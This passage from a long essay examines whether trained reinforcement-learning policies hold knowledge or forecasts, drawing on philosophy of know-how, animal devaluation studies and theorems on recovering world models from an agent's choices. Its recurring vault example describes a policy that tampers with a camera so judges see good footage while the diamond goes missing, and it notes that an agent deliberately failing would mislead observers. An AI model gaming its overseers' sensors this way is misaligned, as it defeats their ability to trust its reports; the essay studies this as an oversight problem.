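Some intellectualists argue directly from intention. On many theories of action, anyone who does something intentionally has a plan, which is a belief about the means. That belief must also amount to knowledge, so someone who defuses a bomb by happening to cut the right wire hasn't defused it intentionally. Since intentional action involves both know-how and knowledge of means, the simplest explanation may be that know-how consists at least partly in knowledge of means. This argument is reasonable for people, who have intentions. It doesn't help with a network, because one would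 need to find the plan before one could call the action intentional.

### Rats, jugglers and an amnesiac

Intellectualism still has opponents. Audi (2018), in *On Intellectualism in the Theory of Action*, sketches an account of practical knowledge that avoids reducing it to knowledge of facts. Animals have long been a difficulty for those who accept this reduction. Suppose a rat has learned to press a bar for food with one paw, and switches to the other paw when the first is hurt. The rat has evidently learned more than one fixed movement. An intellectualist could explain this flexibility by saying the rat knows that pressing the bar is a way to get food, but a rat that simply tends to get the bar down with whichever limb it can use would do the same.

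Stanley and Williamson reply that people also readily say that animals know facts, for example that Fido knows that his owner is arriving. This is less convincing for ants, which seem to know how to carry food home. Intellectualists can also reply that ants resemble people only in being goal-directed, and that a different kind of state produces their behaviour. But if a different kind of state can produce goal-directed success in ants, it can also do so in networks, so a policy's success would no longer be a reason to credit the policy with knowing a fact.

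People can also lose the belief and keep the skill. Brogaard discusses a case by Yuri Cath in which Jodie, who often hallucinates memories of having learned things, learns to juggle on a Saturday. On Sunday her false-memory detector goes off by mistake. She reasonably stops believing that the method she remembers is a way to juggle, but she can still juggle.

Brogaard nevertheless treats know-how as a kind of knowledge of facts, by allowing some knowledge without belief. Jodie is in what Brogaard calls an ability state, which combines a bodily capacity with the information that doing certain things in certain circumstances is a way to juggle. A hamster named Harry knows how to find his food bowl in the same sense. Brogaard calls this "primitive knowledge" and says that someone who could get out of an unfamiliar room by looking around, but hasn't yet done so, lacks it. That person has the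 capacity to find a way out but no information about which procedure would work.

Brogaard's version of intellectualism perhaps suits a trained policy best, since it doesn't require belief or thought. It would credit the vault policy with the primitive knowledge that swinging the panel when a thief appears is a way to keep the footage good. But Brogaard infers from the agent's know-how that this information must be present "at least at some level of information processing." A policy could contain the procedure without the information that the procedure works, as the lookup table does, so someone would have to look inside the policy to find out whether the information is there. Even if it is, it is only information about a way to do something.

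While a baseball is in flight, fielders' eyes jump ahead to where it is going, and these jumps are part of how they catch it. But fielders believe they watch the ball the whole time, so when asked how they catch it, they give a sincere but wrong answer. The accuracy of a sincere report, whether from a fielder or a network, is limited by the information available to the part that produces it.

Intellectualists who use Robert Stalnaker's account of belief can say that the fielders also have a correct belief. To believe p, on this account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. So a fielder who keeps catching balls by a certain method believes that it is a way to catch them. If reward counts as what the policy desires, the vault policy also believes that its method is a way to get reward. But this belief, much like Chandler's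 tacit beliefs, describes the policy's behaviour and doesn't add a state that anyone could read. Stalnaker suggested that intellectualism about know-how is best understood as anti-intellectualism about knowledge and belief.

The best-known evidence from neuroscience comes from a patient, HM. Surgeons treated his severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain, and afterwards he could no longer form memories of new facts or events. He later practised tracing a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror, and he improved over ten trials although he could not have been storing new facts about how to do it. Many researchers conclude that separate systems handle skills and facts, and that know-how belongs to the system for skills.

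But HM couldn't start a trial until someone had told him what the task was. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer take this to show that his know-how drew on both systems, as does Pavese. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, which argues against intellectualism, quotes a theory of slips that fits this account, on which once a skilled person has specified an action at the highest level, its components largely complete it on their own, except at critical choice points.

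Robot policies separate the goal from the movement in a similar way. A vision-language-action model needs an instruction that gives the goal, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and its weights produce the movement. The instruction doesn't include the fact that the cup will knock over a vase on the way, and nothing in HM's case suggests that a well-practised movement has to come with that information.

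### Knowing that as a kind of knowing how

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, reverse the reduction, arguing that knowing a fact is a form of know-how, together with the exercise of that know-how. To know that P, an agent must know how to represent P, ground the representation in P, use it to guide action with respect to P when needed, and store traces of it. They limit the argument to basic empirical knowledge of the sort that most animals have, and exclude scientific theories and mathematics.

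This may sound like good news for the vault policy, which has know-how if it has anything. But only know-how of this particular sort amounts to knowing a fact, and the requirements are strict. Piccinini and Hetherington rely on structural representations, which are systems of internal states whose function is to have five features:

- The relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
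- Each state carries information about its target, in the sense that it makes the target's presence more probable.
- Signals from the target can activate the state.
- The state can sometimes occur without the target, as in memory.
- The states can guide action towards their targets because of the other four features.

Neuroscientists have evidence for all of these in brains. Cells in the visual cortex form a map of the visual field. The visual system receives no signals from the blind spot and fills it in by extrapolating from the surroundings. To show that a state guides action, researchers remove it and look for deficits in behaviour towards its target, or induce it and see whether behaviour changes.

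To know that there is a thief at the pedestal, a policy would need internal states that vary with the thief's position, steer its actions, and can occur when the thief is out of view. A policy that responds to thieves in many positions could easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder, because a network that receives only the current image loses its thief state when a pillar hides the thief. A network with memory might keep that state, so a policy with the right kind of memory could know that there is a thief.

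To know that swinging the panel makes the footage show a diamond, the policy would also need states that represent the panel's effect on the footage, respond to whether the panel has that effect, and change what the policy does accordingly. The policy in the painted-over panel case has shown no sign of such states. It keeps swinging the panel at a blank board, although a better policy might change its behaviour after seeing the blank footage once.

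In animals, this division between present facts and consequences may be less sharp. Piccinini and Hetherington note that neural representations typically evolve so as to simulate how their targets will develop. They suggest that describing what is there now and how it is likely to change captures the content of these representations better than describing only what is there now. If trained policies represent things this way, they do forecast, at least a little. But this finding is about brains, and we can't assume it applies to a network trained only to choose actions.

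Piccinini and Hetherington count knowledge of a fact as explicit when an agent can put the fact into words without much extra computation. An agent can do this if it can move back and forth between an internal simulation and a sentence. A reporter might give a policy the sentences, but if the policy contains no simulation of what the panel does, the sentences must come from another source.

### Habits, skills and reinforcement learning

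A few philosophers have applied these ideas to reinforcement learning. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from Ryle's distinction between habits and skills. Ryle reserved the word "intelligent" for skills. Reciting the alphabet is a habit, in which each performance "is the replica of its predecessors". Climbers are always learning, so mountaineering is a skill, and each performance "is modified by its predecessors".

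Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that an old-fashioned rule-based program has its abilities the way a glass has its fragility, because it does nothing to acquire or maintain them. Systems trained by reinforcement learning acquire theirs through practice and feedback, as animals do. Yet these abilities don't weaken with disuse, and engineers can copy them whole into another machine. In simpler systems, they may also be very reliable under training conditions but fail after a mild change that generally wouldn't confuse a person. Kasirzadeh and McGeer therefore call them "blended" abilities, which match neither human habits nor human skills.

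By Ryle's test, the behaviour of a policy whose weights no longer change looks more like habit than skill, however varied it is. A policy with memory is a less clear case because it can adjust within an episode. If the panel jammed, a skilled guard would notice that the camera could still see the empty pedestal and would try something else. This wouldn't prove that the guard had forecast anything, since it could notice and correct the failure after it happened. Ryle's distinction doesn't separate habit from action based on an expected outcome, though psychologists have experiments that do.

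Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether such systems respond to reasons. A program that improves at a game might understand why one strategy beats another, or it might just adjust its actions to the rewards. They find it plausible that a system sensitive enough to circumstances will have to represent its reasons explicitly. If so, a sufficiently flexible vault policy would represent that the panel hides the theft, because that is the reason for swinging the panel. They don't say how much flexibility is enough, and the claim is a conjecture about future systems.

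*From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021), published in *Philosophy of Science*, makes a more direct case for representations. It replies to radical enactivists, who want cognitive science to do without representations and often cite action control as an example of cognition that needs none. According to the article, research that uses reinforcement learning to study action control can be interpreted in representational terms.

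Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, give a fuller version of the argument. Philosophers have long modelled representation on the "fly detectors" in a frog's eye, cells that fire when a small dark dot moves across the frog's view. Rusanen and colleagues point to states of another kind. Their agent picks the action with the best expected result,

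a = argmaxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. P belongs to a forward model, which predicts how the environment will respond. Neither P nor V detects anything in front of the agent. They stand in for outcomes that haven't happened and may never happen, so Rusanen and colleagues call them goal-directed representations.

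These representations don't have to describe the world accurately as long as they lead to reward. Rusanen and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Schrittwieser and colleagues on a planning system whose hidden states need not match the true state of the environment and can capture whatever helps the system predict and maximise reward. Even a planner of this kind, if put in charge of the vault, might predict high scores from the judges without representing anything about the diamond.

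The argument also depends on the kind of agent. Rusanen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as choosing actions "in light of a predictive world model", and the representations they identify are the forward model and the value estimates. This description fits the planners they discuss, but the bare policy-gradient update trains neither of these. A policy trained with that update alone is only a mapping from observations to actions, and the argument gives no reason to think that this mapping contains a forecast.

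## What a policy, a value estimate and a transition model each store

A policy may contain no forecast, while an agent with a forward model can forecast almost anything it has time to compute. Many agents fall in between. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer nearly any question about the future, from a predictive representation, which stores the answers to a few questions in advance. Stored answers are quick to use but don't help with other questions. So it is useful to ask which questions about consequences a given agent could answer.

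### From action tendency to full forecast

In the formulas below, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′. In the SmartVault, a state might specify where the thief, the panel and the diamond are.

A policy, π(a | s), stores the probability of each action in each state. It shows what the agent will probably do next, but not what will happen as a result.

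A value estimate approximates the total reward that will follow an action:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent takes a and then follows its policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value estimate is a forecast, and it can be wrong. But if judges reward good-looking footage, swinging the panel and locking the thief out could both have a value of 1, and you couldn't tell from that number which of them keeps the diamond safe.

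An agent can learn values without learning how the world works. In Q-learning, the standard example, it acts, sees which state follows, and moves its old estimate a fraction η of the way towards a better one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[R(s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The "max" term assumes the agent will take the best available action from then on. The update uses the observed next state but not its probability, so the agent never has to estimate T.

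The successor representation, which Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state z:

M(s, a, z) = E[1(s₁ = z) + γ1(s₂ = z) + γ²1(s₃ = z) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Each 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state z at that step and 0 otherwise. To get the value of an action, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by that state's reward and adds up the results:

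Q(s, a) = Σ_z M(s, a, z) R(z)

This separates where the agent will go from how good it is to be there. If the vault's states distinguish a full pedestal from an empty one, we can read from M whether the diamond is likely to be gone after the panel swings, but not when it will disappear or what will happen first, because M adds up the visits to each state over time.

The numbers in M also depend on the agent's habits. In Carvalho and colleagues' small example grid, the entry for one square on the way to the goal is 0.66 for an agent that heads straight there and 0.16 for one that wanders at random. An agent that always walks past a cupboard without opening it has zero expected visits to the inside, so telling it that the cupboard now holds a large reward doesn't change its values.

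A transition model stores T(s′ | s, a) itself. With the rewards added, an agent can use it to simulate any sequence of actions, including ones it would never normally take, and to work out all the quantities above. For a fixed policy, the state-by-state version of M follows from the matrix T^π of transitions under that policy:

M = T^π(I − γT^π)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. An outsider with the complete table M could reverse the calculation, since T^π = (I + γM)⁻¹M, and so recover the individual steps, though only for the agent's usual behaviour. The agent doesn't do this when it acts. By Kirsh's measure, which depends on how easily a system can use its information, the individual steps are much less explicit in M than in T.

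### Two rooms

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to the door of room X, where the reward is 1, and the right corridor leads to the door of room Y, where the reward is 0. Each episode ends when the agent enters a room, and the discount factor γ is 1. After training, the agent always goes left.

Now suppose room X's reward falls to −1, and someone tells the agent but doesn't let it walk the corridors again. In this example, telling the agent something means correcting the stored numbers that the news is about. An agent with only a policy stores nothing about room X, so it still goes left. An agent with only value estimates also goes left, because it has stored Q(left) = 1 but not that this reward came from X, so it can't connect the news to that number. A programmer could correct the number by hand, but would first have to know that left leads to X.

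The agent with a successor representation has stored one expected visit to X after going left and one to Y after going right. It also has a separate list of rewards, where it changes X's entry to −1. It then computes

Q(left) = 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1
Q(right) = 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 0

and goes right. The agent with a transition model does the same.

Next, someone restores the original rewards, swaps the doors so that the left corridor leads to Y and the right corridor to X, and again tells the agent. With a transition model, the agent updates where each corridor leads, simulates both routes from the junction, and goes right. With a successor representation, it can correct its entries for the corridors, but its entry for the junction still records one visit to X after going left. That entry stores only a total, with no record that it depended on the corridor, so the agent goes left and ends up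 in Y.

Without the corridors, the doors would open straight off the junction, M and T would contain the same numbers, and one correction would fix both.

| What the agent stores | Question it can answer | Choice after X's reward falls to −1 | Choice after the doors swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What will the agent do? | Left, reward −1 | Left, reward 0 |
| Value estimate | How much reward will follow? | Left, reward −1 | Left, reward 0 |
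| Successor representation | How often will each state occur if the agent behaves as usual? | Right, reward 0 | Left, reward 0 |
| Transition model | What will any action lead to? | Right, reward 0 | Right, reward 1 |

### Critics that don't outlast training

Many agents have a value estimate only during training. It usually comes from a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate the value of the current state. The policy-gradient update uses the difference between the actual reward and the critic's estimate, so an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. Choosing actions doesn't require the critic, so engineers can leave it out of the finished agent.

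According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a language model's critic is typically the same size as its policy. If the critic is a separate network, its forecasts are lost when engineers remove it, although they helped shape the policy's weights. If the critic and the policy share most of their layers, some of what the critic used may remain in those layers. Overseers could also keep the critic and consult it, but in the vault example it would probably give the panel trick a high score, because the judges did.

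Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), DeepSeek's method of comparing answers to the same prompt, doesn't train a critic at all. If a group of G answers earns rewards r₁, …, r_G, the number that replaces R for answer i is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The group's mean replaces the critic's value estimate, but it is an average of rewards already earned. The training program calculates it outside the network and doesn't need it after the update.

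The main attraction of GRPO is that it needs less memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method with a critic, keeps the current policy, a reference copy and a value function in memory, while GRPO needs only the first two. *OR Else* (2026) notes that DeepSeek later used group-relative training at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. Outside language, *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) replaced the critic with a group average on a suite of standard reinforcement learning benchmarks and matched or exceeded PPO.

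So an agent can become competent without its reward training requiring any component to predict even the total reward. Its network might still learn to represent something like a value if that helps it act.

### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists had been testing animals with changes much like the first one in the two rooms. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with illness, so that the rats no longer wanted them, and gave the rats the lever again. This time, pressing it produced nothing. This was essential because a rat that received a pellet could learn from the unpleasant result to stop pressing.

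The rats pressed less. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the devaluation should directly affect pressing only if a rat knows that pressing brings the food and can use the food's current value in deciding whether to press. A bare tendency to press on seeing the lever would have persisted after the illness, just as the bare policy still goes left.

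In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned food for 100 lever presses with rats that had earned it for 500. After the food was devalued, only the rats with less training pressed less. The rats with more training pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, and on the usual account long repetition transfers control from the expected outcome to the surroundings. But more training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

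An overtrained rat might have only a tendency to press, or it might have a stored value that the illness didn't update. Researchers have often modelled habits as model-free learning of values, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points to more recent accounts in which habits grow stronger through repetition itself. The devaluation test can't separate these explanations, because the rat would keep pressing under either one.

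### The difficulty of giving people habits

By 2018, de Wit and colleagues could find only one published experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation, even though people seem to have many habits. In that experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

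De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and two of them tried to replicate this result. In another, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal, and the other group practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that wrist would get no more shocks, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for it. Longer training didn't produce stronger habits in any of the five experiments.

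Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports success with a phone game, in which longer training reduced participants' sensitivity to devaluation. But in an exploratory analysis, people whose learning looked more model-free were more goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits are stored values. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward it used to produce. This changes what the action leads to, as swapping the doors does, and the test didn't detect habits.

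Failing a devaluation test is ambiguous too. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes. They might have unusually strong habits or trouble using what they know about outcomes, and de Wit and colleagues think their results fit the second explanation. A habit can also override accurate knowledge, as when someone who has moved drives to their old house despite knowing where the road goes.

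### Learning the maze before the food arrives

Latent learning is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns what an animal learns without a reward. Hugh Blodgett in 1929, and later Edward Tolman, let rats explore a maze with no food in it. The rats showed no apparent improvement. When food was put in the goal box three to 11 days later, they soon did better than rats that had found food there from the start. They must have learned something about the maze before the food appeared.

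The basic policy-gradient update multiplies every change to the weights by the reward, so if the reward is always zero, the weights never change. A value estimate that starts at zero also stays at zero. A successor representation can improve without any reward, because it only counts visits to states.

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, tested this with simulated agents. The agents explored a grid or a copy of a Tolman maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. They reached the goal faster than agents that had started with the reward. Exploration helped most when it led to the place where the reward would later be, as expected if what an agent stores depends on where it has been. Similarly, rats that experimenters had repeatedly placed on a platform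 in the wrong part of a pool were at first slower to find the correct platform than rats new to the pool, but then overtook them.

Many artificial agents are poor at latent learning. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find objects in mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, and 15 of them served as goals during training. The agents passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. When one of those five became the goal, the agents did much worse than with the trained goals. Giving them records of relevant past episodes helped considerably, but they still fell well short of their performance on trained goals.

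Lampinen and colleagues had also trained the agents to reproduce what they observed, so the result isn't due to the agents ignoring the objects. One version learned to predict the next token in a sequence of observations and actions, which made it partly a predictor. Yet this training did not enable the agents to readily use the routes to the other objects when choosing actions. An agent trained only to act is under even less pressure to learn about things that don't affect its reward.

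### Passing the test without a forecast

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for artificial agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then either sets the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is worthless, and tests the agent without feedback. Since an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, they think its behaviour alone would establish little. They would also check what the agent knows about outcomes and silence the pathway that leads directly from cue to response. If the agent then stopped working for the worthless outcome, habit had probably been overriding what it already knew. Researchers would need to find and switch off the habit pathway, which may be difficult in a network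 trained end to end.

Language-model agents sometimes act as though they were responding only to their surroundings. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, in simulated environments such as ALFWorld. In some situations, all five kept acting without first obtaining a goal they could interpret. This behavior resembles a habit, but the experiment wasn't a devaluation test, because no outcome had lost its value.

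An agent can also pass a devaluation test without a transition model, as the two rooms show. Psychologists long treated success in such tasks as a sign of model-based learning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that the brain could make many of these flexible choices by applying ordinary model-free learning to a successor representation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that better distinguishes a successor representation from a transition model. People learn two sequences of three images, and each sequence ends in a different reward. They then see only the later parts, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and choose between the two starting images. A successor representation would let them choose correctly after the rewards are swapped, but not after the images are swapped.

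An agent may not need even a successor representation. Suppose engineers train a policy in the two rooms over thousands of episodes, with different rewards in X and Y each time, and give it both rewards as inputs. The policy could learn to go left when the first reward is larger and right otherwise. If the inputs are then −1 for X and 0 for Y, it goes right at once. It passes the test by comparing two numbers, and may have no state that represents what is at the end of a corridor. If the engineers had also varied the doors during training and included their positions in the input, the policy could pass the door test in a similar way.

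A devaluation test is therefore most informative when the agent has never had to handle that kind of change. Adams and Dickinson's rats had no history of pressing levers for foods that repeatedly lost their value, but a modern agent may well have trained on something comparable. The policy with two reward inputs still gives some information about the corridors. Someone who varied the rewards and watched which way the agent went could infer that left leads to X, and theorems address how far this kind of inference can go when an agent succeeds at many different goals.

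## Recovering a forecast from an agent's choices

An observer can infer very little from one choice about what an agent expects. Suppose the SmartVault policy sees a stranger outside, can either lock the door or sound the alarm, and always locks the door. If the two actions differ only in the risk of theft, risks of 0.2 after locking and 0.4 after sounding the alarm would explain this. But suppose the alarm also wakes the neighbours, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.3 on a scale where keeping the diamond is worth 1, and locking has no drawback. Then the risks could instead be 0.4 after locking and 0.2 after sounding the alarm. Locking would be worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the alarm 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the agent would still lock the door. To infer a forecast from the choice, the observer also has to know what the agent wants and how much it minds the noise.

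### Why one goal isn't enough

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way to separate a person's beliefs from their desires. If a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility, and the preferences determine a single set of probabilities. This method needs a ranking of all possible actions, including bets that nobody will ever offer, but a policy supplies only the action it takes. It also assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever else happens.

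Without that assumption, many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a unit of reward on nights when a thief comes and a unit on nights when none does. It might think thieves come on half of all nights and value reward equally on both kinds of night. Or it might think they come on a quarter of nights and value reward three times as much on those nights, which would also make it indifferent, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Economists call the second case state-dependent utility. Choices depend only on the product of a state's probability and the value of the prize in that state, so an observer can raise one and lower the other without contradicting any choice.

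Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise another problem with theorems like Savage's. One may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random, and such a policy needn't have learned anything about its environment.

Agents also make mistakes, so the observer has more to guess. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who sees an agent's policy but doesn't know how rational the agent is. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. An agent that always locks the door might be good at pursuing a reward for locking it, or consistently bad at pursuing a reward for leaving it open. Beliefs are part of the planner, so a strange reward combined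 with a false belief can also explain the same policy.

To resolve this ambiguity, the observer needs some assumption, which behaviour alone can't supply, about what the agent is trying to do or how well it does it. Seeing the agent act in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable measure of simplicity can't distinguish the true split from others that would lead to very poor results.

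Suppose the observer knows the reward and knows that the policy is the best one for it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much the policy then reveals about the environment. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. If all environments are equally likely initially, each policy is the best one in an equal share of them, because relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of what they were, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

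For 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, the same amount needed to write down the policy. The transition model of the same environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent numbers, so the policy leaves most of them undetermined. In the vault example, an observer who knows that the agent is optimal and that it cares only about theft can conclude that locking is safer than sounding the alarm, but cannot tell how large either risk is.

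### Goals that work as bets

A goal-conditioned policy gives the observer many more choices to look at. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy, and researchers who infer rewards from behaviour take a world model and a policy and produce a goal. Richens and colleagues do the remaining calculation, in which the policy and the goals are known and the world model isn't. By a world model they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities. Their Theorem 1 assumes that:

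- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other
- the agent sees the full state and its policy is deterministic
- the agent has regret of at most δ on every goal up to depth n, so if the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability v, the agent achieves it with probability at least (1 − δ)v.

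A goal in this setting is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of items in the longest one. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the assumptions hold, the policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of p for every s, a and s′, with error

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The guarantee improves as the agent becomes more successful or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve goals only a tenth as often as the best policy would, must encode accurate transition probabilities in its policy if n is large enough. For the same guarantee, it must handle goals about ten times as deep as a perfect agent would.

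The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we want the probability that the vault's panel covers the lens when the agent swings it. We tell the agent that it can succeed either by first flashing the lights and then having the panel cover the lens at most k times in the next ten swings, or by first ringing a bell and then having the panel cover the lens more than k times. The lights and the bell only show which outcome the agent has committed to. After that, it has to keep getting into position and swinging the panel, but it can't influence how often the panel covers the lens. The best it can do is commit to the likelier outcome, so its first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

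If the panel works with probability 0.7, the number of successes in ten swings follows a binomial distribution. These are the chances around the middle of the range:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | At most 8 |

An optimal agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6, and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is always close to the average, 10p. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, turns the bets into an estimate with a formula that also allows for agents that choose partly at random. With N swings, it is

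p̂ = (1/N) × [ Σₖ (1 − qₖ) − ½ ]

where qₖ is the probability that the agent bets on "at most k", and the sum runs from k = 0 to N. For the optimal agent, seven of the terms are 1 and the rest are 0, so p̂ = (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. If it bet on "more than k" with probability 0.8 at k = 6 and 0.3 at k = 7, and was otherwise the same, the sum would be 7.1 and the estimate 0.66. Ten swings can't give a very precise answer, since any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would lead an optimal agent to make the same eleven bets.

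The papers count depth differently, so their formulas are easy to misread. In Richens and colleagues' bound, n is the number of items in the goal. Each swing adds two items, one for getting into position and swinging and one for the result, and the opening commitment adds one more, so a goal with ten swings has a depth of 21. With p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the bound is √(0.42/20), or about 0.145. Nayebi also calls n the goal depth but uses it to mean the number of attempts, which would be 10 here.

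Forecasts of rare events are hard to recover from an agent's choices. If an outcome has a probability below about 6.7%, it probably won't happen in ten attempts, and an optimal agent makes the same bets as if it were impossible. An agent could be perfect on all the ten-swing goals without distinguishing a panel that never falls off its hinge from one that falls off once in 20 swings. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited depth may not have to learn unlikely transitions. The transitions that matter most for safety may well be unlikely.

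### What the theorem assumes about success

Either-or goals avoid the problem with the lock and the alarm because the goal itself defines success. If the agent dislikes the noise of the bell and this affects its choices, the effect must show up as regret. But the theorem assumes that the agent is competent at its goals in the real environment. An agent that was trying to fail would make the opposite bet every time, and an observer who assumed it was competent would get a wrong estimate from its choices. The theorem excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity only through its assumption about regret.

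Checking that assumption means letting the agent attempt the ten-swing goals many times. But anyone who watches those attempts can count how often the panel covers the lens, and then doesn't need to infer it from the agent's choices. People can learn something new from the recovered model only if they can check the agent on some goals and reasonably trust its competence on others. That might be true of a very general agent. It is doubtful for a robot policy trained on instructions like "put the cup on the shelf", since its training may not have included any goal that resembles a bet.

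Some of the other assumptions exclude what makes the SmartVault difficult. If a thief leaves with the diamond and the agent can't get it back, some states are unreachable from others. The agent also doesn't see the full state, since a photograph clipped to the lens looks just like a diamond on the pedestal. Someone also has to state each goal in terms of the environment's states, so this method can't recover a forecast about a form of tampering that nobody has thought of.

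Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. At every training length, the agents failed completely on some goals, with a regret of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure seems to work as long as an agent does well on average.

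However, each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan, so none was model-free. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so this was a fair test of whether it can find a model that exists, but it is not evidence that an agent trained only to act would have one. For the agents with the least training, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Presumably most of the remaining error came from the agents' own estimates, so more questioning could not remove it.

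### An agent that looks one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this comes from the agents' short-sightedness, not from a weakness in the proof. If an agent is optimal for every goal that has to come true immediately after its first action, and for no others, no procedure can use its policy to put any limits on a transition probability beyond the trivial ones of 0 and 1.

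In an environment where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, every policy is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Any policy the observer sees could therefore come from such an environment, with any value for the probability in question.

The policy still reveals comparisons. If the agent locks the door when its goal is for the diamond to be safe at the next step, then locking is at least as likely to achieve this as sounding the alarm. But the observer learns only that, which is no more than the single choice at the start revealed. Multi-step goals are more informative because they let the agent choose between betting that an event will happen and betting that it won't, over several attempts.

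### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

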